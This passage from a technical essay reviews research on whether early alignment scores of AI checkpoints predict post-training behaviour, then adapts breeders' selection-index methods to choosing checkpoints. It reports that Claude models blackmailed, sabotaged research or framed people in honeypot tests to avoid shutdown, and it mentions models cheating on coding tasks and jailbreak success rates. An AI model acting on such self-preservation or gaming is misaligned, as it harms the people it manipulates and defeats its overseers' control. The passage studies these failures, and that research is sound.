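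This evidence is consistent with the proposed cause but doesn't establish it. The probes compared models with 0% and 25% of 4chan text, but toxicity under steering was lowest at 10% and rose again beyond that, so a clearer representation can't be the only factor. The benefit was also less certain under deliberate attack. With strong steering, attacks succeeded on 38.5% of 200 harmful prompts for the model with 10% 4chan text and on 46% for the clean model, a difference of about 1.5 standard errors. The experiment also covers only toxicity in a small model. A rater can recognise toxicity, but not deception, from the text alone.

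### Documents about AI that behaves well or badly

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) studied behaviour closer to what developers fear from advanced AI, testing whether models learn to misbehave from training on text about AI that misbehaves. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining. For some models, about 1% of the text was synthetic documents, such as news reports and film summaries, in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice and acted well. For others, the AI in the documents acted badly.

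The test has 4,174 questions, each offering an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The researchers wrote the synthetic documents around 2,671 of these questions and held out the other 1,503, which were drawn from a textbook. All the models then went through the same SFT and DPO, based on the Olmo 3 recipe.

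The next table shows how often models chose the misaligned action on the 2,671 questions. "Late" means the documents appeared only in an extra billion tokens of training after midtraining. In the last column, a system prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Documents added | Base model | After SFT and DPO | After SFT and DPO, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
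| None | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| None, and most text about AI removed | 30.9% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Aligned, throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Aligned, midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Aligned, late | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| Misaligned, throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Misaligned, midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
| Misaligned, late | 73.5% | 45.7% | 42.6% |

Most of the advantage from aligned documents remained after post-training. The model trained on them throughout scored 35.5 points better than the unfiltered model before post-training, and 21.7 points better after SFT and DPO, or 24.2 with the system prompt.

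The model trained on misaligned documents throughout scored 6.1 points worse than the unfiltered model before post-training and 8.0 points better after it, or 12.6 points better with the system prompt. On the textbook questions, the two base models scored almost the same, at 40.1% and 39.6%. After post-training with the system prompt, the model trained on misaligned documents scored 14.5% and the unfiltered model 31.3%, a difference of about 17 points that could not be seen in the base models' scores.

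Like Li and colleagues on toxicity, Tice and colleagues suggest that examples of bad behaviour early in training make the behaviour easier for post-training to target. But timing matters, because the model that read misaligned documents throughout saw about 11 times as many as the two that read them later, yet only the later two ended up worse than the unfiltered model. The first model's rate also fell sharply at the start of midtraining, before any post-training and while it was still reading misaligned documents. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for this.

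Documents added late had the largest effect on the base score, but part of that effect disappeared after post-training. The model trained on aligned documents late scored 0.9% before post-training and 15.2% after, while the model trained on them throughout went from 9.2% to 13.2%. A base test may therefore favour whichever candidate was trained on relevant text most recently. The early scores of finished and unfinished pretraining runs were hard to compare for a similar reason.

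The researchers also added aligned documents to models trained without most text about AI, bringing the total to 11 variants. Across all 11, base scores and final scores with the system prompt have a rank correlation of 0.79. Choosing the variant with the lowest base score would have given a final rate of 9.4%, compared with 7.3% for the best variant and an average of 21.1%. But among the six variants with aligned documents, the rank correlation is −0.14. The base score was therefore very useful for rejecting poor training recipes but didn't help choose among the good ones. The variants share much of their pretraining, so they provide less evidence than 11 independent models would.

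Each variant was trained only once, which took about 20,000 GPU-hours. The reported margins of error, mostly 1 to 2 points, account for changes in the wording and order of the questions, but not for differences between random seeds. The larger gaps are probably real, but models a few points apart could easily change order. The training also didn't include RL, which is now a large part of post-training.

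Differences on a separate personality test mostly disappeared after post-training. So even within this one set of models, an early difference in one kind of aligned behaviour could persist while another faded.

### The same documents followed by reasoning RL

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) adds the missing RL stage. Researchers midtrained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 of the aligned documents from Tice and colleagues, and another copy on 230,000 of the misaligned ones. A third copy was not midtrained. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training, which made the effect of the documents alone easier to see.

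As expected, of the three copies, the one with aligned documents scored highest on the original multiple-choice questions and the one with misaligned documents scored lowest. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions.

The order did not hold on other tests. The researchers ran seven chat tests, including tests of deception in realistic conversations and compliance with the company's written rules for its models. The copies trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same on five. The copy trained on aligned documents did better on a blackmail scenario, and the one trained on misaligned documents did better on questions about difficult trade-offs affecting people's well-being. Both scored at least as well as the copy trained on neither set. On agentic tasks, such as coding tasks that the models could pass only by cheating,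 the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

The documents may therefore have two separate effects. They can make a model more familiar with a kind of misbehaviour, which would help later training whether the documents describe good or bad conduct. They can also make the model more or less inclined to misbehave, and a base score mainly measures this second effect. The aligned documents in Tice and colleagues' study often describe an AI that considers a misaligned action and rejects it, so they could provide both benefits. This would explain why aligned documents did best after SFT and DPO, while misaligned documents still did better than none. OpenAI offers the familiarity idea only as a hypothesis, and notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few for a stronger effect.

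The wording of the test matters too. Tice and colleagues wrote thousands of documents for each of their main test questions. Fictional stories about kind and reliable AI characters helped much less, and they acknowledge that the documents' similarity to the test may be the main reason for the difference. Their textbook questions help check for simple memorisation, but they have the same format as the main ones and cover similar risks, so they can't establish that a model will behave well in a long conversation or while using tools.

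### When to introduce safety data

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, measured how often models complied with harmful requests at three points instead of two: as base models, after instruction tuning, and after further fine-tuning on school mathematics, which can weaken safety training even though the data are harmless. They pretrained four models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. For three of the models, they added harmful material rewritten to explain the dangers, along with examples of refusing harmful requests, starting at 0%, 20% or 60% of the way through training. Until then, these models trained only on text that a filter had judged safe. The fourth model trained only on safe text throughout.

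With ordinary sampling, the base models given safety data starting 20% or 60% of the way through training were the safest, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. Intermediate starting points were still best after instruction tuning. After the mathematics fine-tuning, starting at 20% gave the strongest results, and starting at 0% also did well. A team that selected the 20% model early would therefore have had good results at every stage, whereas the 60% model's advantage might have shrunk in the last one.

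The best start time also depended on how the model generated text. In one version of the experiment, the researchers inserted a tag into harmful passages during pretraining. When the model wrote an answer, a search procedure dropped the continuations most likely to lead to that tag. With this procedure, starting at 0% was best at all three points. In Falconer's terms, safety under ordinary sampling and safety under the search are two traits, so a team needs to run its early test with the generation method its final product will use.

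A clear internal representation may make a model safer mainly when a later method uses it. Probes separated safe from unsafe text best in the models that started earliest, especially with the tags. Those models were the safest when the search could use the tags, but not under ordinary sampling. In the 4chan experiment, steering, which acts directly on the model's internal representation, changed toxicity far more than SFT did.

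The models that started earlier also saw more safety data in total. Sam and colleagues point out that safety did not simply rise with the amount of data, so timing seems to matter too. The spread they report comes from sampling answers five times, so it doesn't show how much the results would change if they repeated the pretraining.

### A test that every candidate passes

An early alignment score can also fail because the test is too easy. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained small models in an invented medical world, where harmful requests were for drugs that would cause particular injuries. After SFT, all the models refused direct harmful requests, so a test using only those would have ranked them equally. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on harmless data and tried again to get harmful answers.

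| Treatment of harmful pretraining text | Harmful answers after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Rewritten to describe the danger | 62.0% |
| Removed | 43.2% |
| Removed, with regular safety judgments inserted in the remaining text | 2.2% |

The differences existed before the fine-tuning, but direct requests did not reveal them. They appeared in a harder test, in which the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's answer. The rates were then 43.0%, 30.6% and 7.6%, in the same order as the later results. This experiment used models with only 135 million parameters in a very simple world. With larger models trained on ordinary text, the researchers again found almost no harmful answers to direct requests but clear differences under attack.

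When every candidate checkpoint scores near zero, the test is a very unreliable way to choose among them, even if it correctly describes their ordinary behaviour. This problem is most likely with safety tests, because standard post-training is good at teaching models to refuse obviously harmful requests.

### How later data can override an early gain

*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examined how easily later training can undo an early gain. In its invented setting, a model assigns ships' crews to trading runs. One group of midtraining documents described dispatchers who follow a charter that shares work fairly, and another described dispatchers who always choose the cheapest crew. The largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, has about 110 billion parameters and was trained on 190 million tokens from one group or the other.

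After general instruction tuning, each model trained on 8,192 example assignments in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. In tests where the two conflicted, the model midtrained on charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the one midtrained on price documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The training examples fitted both motives, so each model kept the one from midtraining.

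They then changed 164 of the examples (2%) so that the correct answer contradicted what the model had read in midtraining. The charter model's rate fell from 90% to 13%, and the price model's fell from 92% to 46%. The charter model may have fallen further because earlier training had already taught it something about maximising profit.

An early test of motives would have predicted the final result well with one dataset and badly with the other, although 98% of the examples were the same. Adding even a small dataset to post-training can therefore change the correlation between stages enough that a team needs to estimate it again.

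A conversation with the final model would not have revealed the problem. Answers from the charter model that now chose the cheapest crew still showed knowledge of the charter and a stated preference for following rules over making money, about as often as answers from the model that followed the charter. If the early and final scores had both come from questions about the model's values, they would have been similar and would not have shown the change in its behavior.

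The amount of later training seems to matter less than whether it conflicts with the gains from earlier training. In experiments with documents about a model's intended values, Anthropic varied the number of later alignment examples from 1,250 to 80,000. Models trained on the documents first did better at every dataset size than models trained only on the examples. In these experiments, both stages trained the models toward the same behavior.

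Baines and colleagues also replaced the example assignments with RL for a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model. With supervised examples that were consistent with both motives, charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points over a model without them. With RL on the same kind of task and no written reasoning, they raised it by only 8 points. When the model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

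Early training also only partly made up for gaps in the later examples. When the later examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules, early training on charter documents raised GLM's adherence to the other two from 19% to 53%, and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's from 26% to 37%. In a separate experiment with an invented programming language, adherence to rules missing from the later examples fell as fine-tuning continued. Most of these results come from one seed and a simple task, so the exact percentages are less informative than the size of the effect from so few examples.

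### Training on material that resembles the test

In an earlier study, Claude models sometimes used blackmail in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct this. The main test is a set of "honeypots" that give a model a goal and a chance to pursue it by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did one of these things 22% of the time.

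The researchers began by generating thousands of similar scenarios and fine-tuning the model on transcripts in which it behaved well. With about 30 million tokens, the rate fell only to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the transcripts also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, and to about 1% when the training data increased to 85 million tokens.

The honeypot score improved to a level that, taken alone, suggested the problem was nearly solved, partly because training had prepared the model for the honeypots. A separate automated assessment, which covered a wider range of misbehaviour, did not improve in the same way.

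In another dataset, users asked for advice about ethical dilemmas and the model gave careful answers, but no scenario tempted the AI itself. Three million tokens of this data reduced the honeypot rate about as much as 85 million tokens of practice scenarios had, and the resulting model did best on the wider assessment. A team looking only at the honeypot rate would have rated the two models about equal.

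A longer honeypot test wouldn't have helped. Suppose candidates' general tendency to misbehave has variance 4, and practice on similar scenarios adds independent differences with variance 12 that affect only this test. Even without noise, the test's correlation with the general tendency is √(4/16), or 0.5. Repeating the test would give the same scores, so its reliability would look perfect. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, practising for the test produces a causal Goodhart effect.

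The concern also applies to released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on the synthetic honeypots and almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations very different from that training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4.

Kutasov and colleagues also tracked four early versions of a smaller Claude model through RL that targeted harmlessness. One had received only generic SFT. The other three were first trained on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why, and then received different kinds of SFT. The versions trained on the documents began RL with better alignment scores and kept their advantage during it. This held on the honeypots, on questions about the constitution and on the wider assessment,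 so familiarity with one test probably doesn't explain the result. But this RL, unlike the RL in OpenAI's experiment, rewarded aligned behaviour and may have reinforced the documents' effect.

Anthropic's later experience has been mixed. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This general judgment, from a statement of research priorities, doesn't show how often an early score would mislead a team, but it comes from people who investigate such failures in current models.

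Training against a benchmark can also work as intended. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents searched for training methods that improved scores on several safety benchmarks at once. For ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and in audits with longer conversations. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that RL on realistic scenarios improved scores on dozens of alignment benchmarks, including in areas outside the training data.

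These successes are good evidence that some gains from targeted training are not narrow. Using several benchmarks or varied scenarios may be part of the reason, since a model can't improve on all of them by learning the pattern of one. But a gain that carries over to a new test may not last through another training stage. In the charter models, a trait was present at one stage and nearly gone after the next.

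### Sorting the cases

| Early difference | Later training or wider test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned documents or none | SFT and DPO | Carried over |
| Constitution documents or none | RL for harmlessness | Carried over |
| Safety data after 20% of pretraining or never | Instruction tuning, then mathematics | Carried over |
| Charter or price documents | Examples that fit both motives | Carried over |
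| Charter documents | The same examples, with 2% favouring price | Mostly lost |
| Clean text or 10% 4chan text | DPO | Reversed |
| No added documents or misaligned ones throughout | SFT and DPO | Reversed |
| Practice on honeypots | Wider alignment assessment | Measured the test |
| Aligned or misaligned documents | Chat and agentic tests after reasoning RL | Measured the test |

In experiments where the early order held, later training either supported the early difference or left it alone. This effect is more informative than the type of later training, because SFT, DPO and RL each preserved an early advantage in one experiment and weakened or reversed one in another.

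In both reversals, the candidate that looked worse before post-training had read more examples of bad behaviour during pretraining, and post-training then reduced that behaviour more effectively. The worst base model is not necessarily the best choice, because the model stayed worse when the misaligned documents came late, and too much 4chan text reduced the benefit. But a low score before post-training is a weak reason to discard a candidate if its data contained unusually many examples of the behaviour that post-training will target.

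The candidates in these experiments also varied much more than the checkpoints a team would ordinarily choose between, because the researchers designed their training data to differ. Recipes that all contain aligned documents are more like the six variants whose base scores hardly predicted their final order. None of these experiments compares the aligned behaviour of SFT checkpoints from a single run before and after RL, so the evidence on choosing between such checkpoints is still indirect.

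A test that resembles some candidates' training data is a problem even if no later stage follows. The problem is worst when some candidates' data match the test more closely than others', because the closest match gains an advantage that has little to do with how the model behaves elsewhere. If all the candidates' data match the test equally closely, the scores may all be too high and still rank the candidates in roughly the right order.

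## Combining several early measurements into one selection index

A team choosing a checkpoint usually has several early scores for each, such as accuracy, pass@64, validation loss, output entropy and a handful of safety tests. Picking the leader on one score ignores the rest, and adding the scores counts the same ability twice if two tests overlap. Breeders handle this with a selection index, a weighted sum of measurements, with weights chosen so that the sum predicts the target as well as possible. Smith proposed it for plants in 1936, and Hazel's *The genetic basis for constructing selection indexes* (1943) extended it to livestock.

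### Finding the weights

The method uses two weighted sums. The target, H, adds up the true final values of the traits the developer cares about, each multiplied by its importance:

H = a1·T1 + a2·T2 + …

Nobody can observe H at the time of the choice. The index, I, adds up the early scores, each expressed as a difference from the average candidate:

I = b1·X1 + b2·X2 + …

The best weights b are those that make the average squared difference between I and H as small as possible. With two scores, that average is

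b1²·P11 + 2·b1·b2·P12 + b2²·P22 − 2·b1·c1 − 2·b2·c2 + variance of H

where P11 and P22 are the variances of the two scores, P12 is their covariance, and c1 and c2 are their covariances with H. Setting the derivative with respect to each weight to zero gives two equations:

b1·P11 + b2·P12 = c1

b1·P12 + b2·P22 = c2

Beavis, Lamkey and colleagues, in *Multiple Trait Selection*, write the same equations for any number of measurements as Pb = Ga, so that

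b = P⁻¹Ga

For checkpoints, the three inputs are as follows:

- **P** holds the variances and covariances of the early scores, including noise. A team can estimate it without any further training.
- **G** holds the covariance of each early score with each true final trait. These depend on the score's reliability and on the between-stage correlation, so the team needs candidates that it has trained to the end.
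- **a** holds the importance of each final trait. This is the developer's judgment, and no experiment can supply it.

Multiplying by P⁻¹ corrects for the overlap between scores, which prevents what van der Werf calls double counting. The same weights also maximise the correlation between I and H. Breeders call this correlation the accuracy of the index, and it equals the standard deviation of I divided by that of H. It takes the place of hX·rA in the formula for expected gain:

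gain = i × accuracy × σH

### Two scores and one target

Take two early scores, both scaled to a standard deviation of 1, that correlate 0.42 and 0.60 with the true final value. The first matches the safety test in the earlier example with ten checkpoints, which had a reliability of 0.5 and a between-stage correlation of 0.6. If the two scores correlate r with each other, the weights are

b1 = (0.42 − 0.60r) / (1 − r²)

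b2 = (0.60 − 0.42r) / (1 − r²)

At r = 0.3, the weights are 0.26 and 0.52, and the index's accuracy is √(0.26 × 0.42 + 0.52 × 0.60), or 0.65. The expected gain from choosing among the ten checkpoints is 2.0 points with the first score, 2.8 with the second and 3.0 with the index.

At r = 0.8, the first weight is −0.17 and the second is 0.73. If two checkpoints have the same second score, the one with the higher first score should finish lower, even though the first score is a useful predictor by itself. This could happen if the first test mainly measures familiarity with an answer format, and that familiarity also raises the second score but disappears during later training. Subtracting part of the first score would then remove some of the effect of familiarity from the second.

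The first score's weight becomes negative once r exceeds 0.42/0.60, or 0.7. In one of Kang and colleagues' comparisons, accuracy after SFT correlated 0.75 with the final result and pass@64 correlated 0.95. An index of the two would therefore give accuracy a negative weight if accuracy and pass@64 correlated above about 0.79. But the benefit of a negative weight can be small. At r = 0.8, the index correlates 0.61 with the final result, barely better than the 0.60 from the second score alone.

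A measurement can improve a selection index even if it has no relation to the target. Young (1961), in *A further examination of the relative efficiency of three methods of selection*, shows that adding such a measurement multiplies the gain by 1/√(1 − r²), where r is its correlation with the useful score. Suppose answer length correlates 0.6 with an automatic judge's score but not at all with final behaviour. Correcting the score for length would increase the expected gain by 25%.

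An index can also include measurements from relatives. In van der Werf's examples, adding records from five full siblings and ten half-siblings to an animal's own record raises accuracy from 0.32 to 0.43 at a heritability of 0.10, and from 0.55 to 0.65 at 0.30. A team could similarly combine a checkpoint's score with scores from other runs of the same recipe, which would help most when the test is noisy.

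### Several goals at once

If the traits are uncorrelated, each weight in a breeder's index is the trait's importance multiplied by its heritability. Beavis and colleagues report that these simple weights are nearly as good as the full solution as long as correlations stay below about 0.3 in absolute value. For checkpoints, the slope from regressing final values on early scores replaces heritability. An important trait can therefore get a small weight if its early test is poor.

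As an example with correlated traits, suppose a team has an early capability test and an early safety test. Their scores are uncorrelated and, like the final traits, have a standard deviation of 1. The capability test correlates 0.6 with final capability and −0.3 with final safety. The safety test correlates 0.5 with final safety and is uncorrelated with final capability. If the team values both final traits equally, the weight on the capability test is 0.6 − 0.3, or 0.3, and the weight on the safety test is 0.5. The capability test gets the smaller weight, although it predicts its own trait better, because high scores on it also predict lower final safety.

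Van der Werf describes a two-step procedure that produces the same ranking. The team first predicts each final trait from all the early scores, then adds the predictions, weighted by importance. This lets the team see each checkpoint's predicted capability and safety separately, and change its priorities without re-estimating anything. This flexibility matters most when goals conflict, because the best choice is then much more sensitive to the importance weights.

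### Cut-offs and one trait at a time

There are two simpler ways to select for several traits. Tandem selection improves one trait for some generations and then moves to the next. A developer would be doing this if it selected checkpoints on reasoning for one release and on honesty for the next. Culling sets a minimum score for each trait and drops every candidate that falls below any of them.

In 1942 Hazel and Lush compared index selection with culling and tandem selection for uncorrelated traits of equal importance. The index performed best, followed by culling and then tandem selection. With n traits, the index gains √n times as much per generation as tandem selection, which is 41% more with two traits and 73% more with three.

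Young extended the comparison to traits of unequal importance, counting a trait as more important if it is more valuable, heritable or variable. The table shows how much more the index gains than culling when selecting for two uncorrelated traits.

| Share of candidates kept | Equal importance | One trait twice as important | One trait three times as important |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 9% | 5% |
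| 20% | 12% | 8% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% | 7% | 5% |
| 5% | 9% | 7% | 5% |

The index never does worse than culling, but its advantage is modest if selection is strict or one trait dominates. The correlation between the measured traits matters more. When a team keeps 10% of candidates and the traits are equally important, the index gains 3% more than culling if the traits correlate +0.5, but 22% more if they correlate −0.5. With a negative correlation, few candidates do well on both traits, and culling drops many that are excellent on one but slightly below the cut-off on the other.

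Young's figures also assume the best cut-offs. To keep 10% of candidates when two traits are equally important, a breeder should keep the top 32% on each. If one trait is three times as important, the breeder should keep the top 11% on that trait and the top 91% on the other. Round-number cut-offs that a team sets by habit would usually do worse.

### When a cut-off is the better choice

Céron-Rojas and Crossa (2018), in *Linear Selection Indices in Modern Plant Breeding*, describe a main feature of the index: extra merit in one trait can offset slight defects in another. This is a drawback if the developer would never accept the trade. If a model that gives usable instructions for making a weapon is unfit for release however good it is at mathematics, no weighted sum of traits can correctly describe its value. In the book's foreword, the geneticist Daniel Gianola calls the weighted sum "somewhat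 naïve" for a similar reason, since the value of improving one trait may depend on the level of another.

A team can combine cut-offs with an index by dropping candidates that fail a safety requirement and ranking the rest. This sacrifices little capability if safety and capability scores are unrelated. For example, dropping three of ten checkpoints for low safety scores lowers the expected capability score of the best remaining one from 1.54 standard deviations above the mean to 1.35. Cut-offs also save money when some tests are expensive, because candidates that fail a cheap test don't need the others. Ranking by an index requires every score for every candidate, unless the team selects over several stages.

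The multiplicative index, which Beavis and colleagues trace to a 1963 paper by Elston, subtracts a minimum acceptable value from each score and multiplies the results. With minimums of 60 for safety and 50 for capability, a checkpoint that scores 62 and 80 gets 2 × 30, or 60, while one that scores 70 and 70 gets 10 × 20, or 200. A checkpoint close to either minimum therefore can't easily win by having a high score on the other measure. This index needs no estimates of correlations or reliabilities, but breeders can only approximate the gain it will produce.

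An early cut-off cannot guarantee final behaviour. If an early safety test has an accuracy of 0.6, a checkpoint that scores one standard deviation above average still has a 23% chance of finishing with below-average safety. A cut-off can also remove the wrong candidates, as in the experiment with 4chan text, where a limit on the toxicity of base models would have dropped the ones that were least toxic after DPO. Any requirement for the final model must be tested on the final model, and an early cut-off is worthwhile only if checkpoints that pass it are more likely to meet that requirement.

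### Holding one trait constant

Sometimes a breeder wants to improve several traits without changing another, such as raising the growth of an animal that is already the right size. In 1959 Kempthorne and Nordskog devised a restricted index for this purpose. It minimises the same squared difference as the ordinary index, on the condition that the index has zero covariance with the true value of the restricted trait. If g is the column of G for that trait, the condition is g′b = 0, and the new weights are

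restricted b = b − P⁻¹g × (g′b) / (g′P⁻¹g)

The weights P⁻¹g best predict the restricted trait. The formula subtracts a multiple of them from the ordinary weights, chosen to make the expected change in that trait zero.

In the example with capability and safety tests, an index for capability alone puts all its weight on the capability test. Holding safety constant requires −0.3·b1 + 0.5·b2 = 0, so the safety test gets 0.6 times the weight of the capability test. The next table shows the expected results of choosing the best of ten checkpoints, in standard deviations of the final traits.

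| Selection on | Change in final capability | Change in final safety |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test alone | +0.92 | −0.46 |
| Index that holds safety constant | +0.79 | 0 |
| Index that values both equally | +0.48 | +0.42 |

The restriction prevents the loss of safety but reduces the gain in capability by 14%. An ordinary index would produce the same ranking if the developer valued one standard deviation of safety 0.53 times as much as one standard deviation of capability. A developer who values safety more than that would do better with an ordinary index, because the restricted one forgoes safety improvements that are worth more to them than the capability they would lose.

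Restricting a trait can reduce the total gain much more when that trait would otherwise have improved. Céron-Rojas and Crossa simulated a maize population with four traits and kept the top 10% of plants. The expected gain in total merit was 17.81 without restrictions and 6.87 with the first trait held constant. That trait had contributed only 7.90 of the original gain. Most of the remaining loss came from the second trait, which had improved partly through its correlation with the first. The gain fell to 5.54 with two traits held constant and to 4.12 with three.

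A restricted index holds the trait constant only on average. The checkpoint a team chooses may be well above or below that average in safety, and errors in the estimated covariances can shift the average too. The index therefore suits a trait that should not drift over many choices, but a cut-off is more suitable when each model must meet a limit. Young notes that breeders can also hold a trait constant with two cut-offs, by balancing how strict they are.

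### Weights estimated from few runs

The formula gives the best weights only if P and G are exactly right. According to Hazel, a breeder has to know the importance, standard deviation and heritability of every trait, and both the observed and the genetic correlation between every pair. For five traits, that makes 35 numbers. The breeder decides the five importance values and has to estimate the other 30 numbers.

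Kumar, Burdon and Garrick, in *Impact of errors of estimating multivariate genetic parameters on selection efficiency*, used simulations to measure how much poor estimates reduce the gain from selection. They drew samples of 25 to 200 half-sib families with 15 members each, estimated the weights for two to four traits, and compared the resulting gain with the gain from the true weights. With 25 families, the estimated weights achieved 70.9% of that gain, while using the importance weights directly, without estimation, achieved 82.9%. With 200 families, the estimated weights were clearly better, at 95.3%. When non-genetic influences on the traits were also correlated, the importance weights were still slightly ahead with 100 families and four traits.

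A similar calculation for checkpoints uses the two scores that correlate 0.42 and 0.60 with the final value. Suppose a team estimates the weights of these scores by regression on data from 20 full training runs, and the final test has a reliability of 0.5. The table assumes normal distributions and shows the average accuracy when the team applies the weights to new candidates.

| Weights | Scores correlate 0.3 | Scores correlate 0.8 |
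|---|---|---|
| True best weights | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Second score alone | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Equal weights | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Estimated from 20 runs | about 0.56 | about 0.50 |
| Average of estimated and equal weights | about 0.63 | about 0.57 |

In both cases, the estimated weights do worse than equal weights and worse than the second score alone. At a correlation of 0.3, the team would need more than 70 full runs before its estimated weights matched equal weights. At a correlation of 0.8, equal weights do worse than the better score alone, but a team with only 20 runs may not be sure which score is better.

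Sales and Hill (1976), in *Effect of sampling errors on efficiency of selection indices*, study the effect of adding a second trait to improve selection for a first. Errors in the estimates usually make the benefit look larger than it is. If the second trait is useless, the predicted benefit equals the real loss from including it, so an apparent improvement of 3% would be a loss of 3%. The loss from estimation is roughly a quarter of the squared ratio of the standard error of the first trait's heritability to the heritability itself. With a heritability of 0.5 and a standard error of 0.25, the loss is about 6%.

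The problem is much smaller when all the measurements cover the same trait. In a companion paper on combining an animal's own record with its siblings' records, Sales and Hill found that about 20 families can be enough to keep the average loss below 1%. A team therefore takes little risk by pooling scores from several runs of one recipe. Weighing accuracy against entropy and a safety test is riskier, because the weights depend on many more uncertain numbers.

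### Reducing the damage

Kumar and colleagues recommend moving the estimated weights part of the way towards fixed ones:

new weights = k × estimated weights + (1 − k) × fixed weights

The best value of k was 0.65 with 25 families, 0.75 with 50, 0.84 with 100 and 0.91 with 200. With 25 families, the best value fell from 0.74 for two traits to 0.58 for four. The data are little help in choosing k, because the gain predicted from the same estimates fell as k decreased, even when the true gain was rising. A team should therefore set k in advance from the number of full runs and measurements. For scores that don't correspond one-to-one to final traits, equal weights on standardised scores are a natural choice for the fixed part, with the sign reversed for validation loss.

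This correction helped most when the most important traits were the least heritable. Alignment may well be such a case, because a small audit for deception is usually noisier than a long math test.

Another remedy is to change the matrices before calculating the weights. Sampling error makes some combinations of scores look too reliable and others not reliable enough, and it can produce negative reliabilities. Hayes and Hill proposed "bending" in *Reducing sampling errors in constructing genetic selection indices*. Bending pulls these reliabilities towards their average, and it improved the gain in their simulations. In one of Kumar and colleagues' harder cases, with 50 families and three traits, the best amount of bending achieved 83.5% of the possible gain, and moving towards fixed weights achieved 85.6%. Bending by an amount set from the sample size alone achieved 78.2%. Ridge regression,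 which adds a constant to the diagonal of P, was consistently worse than these methods.

A team can also reduce the number of uncertain quantities. It can estimate P from all its early candidates, including those it never trains further, and save the full runs for estimating G. It can also leave out scores that add little. Removing the first score from the two-score index would lower accuracy by 8% if the scores correlate 0.3, but by 1% if they correlate 0.8. That 1% is less than the team would lose by estimating an extra weight from 20 runs.

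## How many candidates to carry into the next stage

An index can combine only the scores a team already has, and the team gets them one stage at a time. Accuracy and entropy are available for every checkpoint after SFT, but a score after RL exists only for the checkpoints the team trains further. Poultry breeders face the same delay, because they can measure some traits in young birds and others only in laying hens. They cull on the first measurements, measure the survivors, and cull again. In both cases, how many to keep at the first cut depends on how well the early measurements predict the target and how much the later ones cost.

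### Choosing twice

The statistician William Cochran set out the theory of selecting in successive steps in 1951. S. S. Y. Young, who compared the index with culling, extended it in 1964 to several traits at each step, and E. P. Cunningham developed it further in 1975. With two stages, the procedure is as follows:

1. Calculate an index from the first measurements and keep the candidates with the highest values.
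2. Correct the variances and covariances for that cut, because the survivors are more alike than the original group.
3. Measure the survivors again and calculate a second index from the old and new measurements together.
4. Keep the candidates with the highest values on the second index.

For any two measurements X and Y, the correction after selecting on a first index I is

corrected cov(X, Y) = cov(X, Y) − k × cov(X, I) × cov(Y, I) / variance of I

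where k is the share of the index's variance that the cut removes. Breeders still use this correction, and the documentation of an R package, selection.index's *Multistage Phenotypic Selection Indices*, credits it to Cochran and Cunningham.

A team has 20 SFT checkpoints and a budget for four RL runs. The early test has a reliability of 0.5 and the final test 0.8, the true final values have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the between-stage correlation is 0.6. If the team scales the early score to a standard deviation of 1, its covariance with the true final value is √0.5 × 0.6 × 3, or 1.27. Keeping the top four, or 20%, cuts the variance of the early scores by a fraction k of 0.78. The variance of true final values therefore falls from 9 to 9 − 0.78 × 1.27², or about 7.7. With this smaller variance, the team should expect the choice among the four finished models to add 2.5 points,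 rather than the 2.8 it would expect with the original variance.

The second index's weights don't need correcting if it includes every score used for the first cut, because selecting on a score doesn't change the slope when final values are regressed on that score. In the example, a lead of one standard deviation on the early test adds 0.3 points to the index, while the same lead on the final test adds 2.6. Leaving out the early score at this stage would therefore hardly worsen the selection. If the final test were a small audit with a reliability of 0.2, the two scores would get nearly equal weights.

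### Optimum and decorrelated indices

Xu and Muir call the method "updating" in *Selection index updating* because each new index contains all the measurements so far. The best index at each stage is usually correlated with the one before it, so the first cut distorts the distribution of the second index. Finding the best cut-offs then takes numerical integration, which was slow for many stages on the computers of the time.

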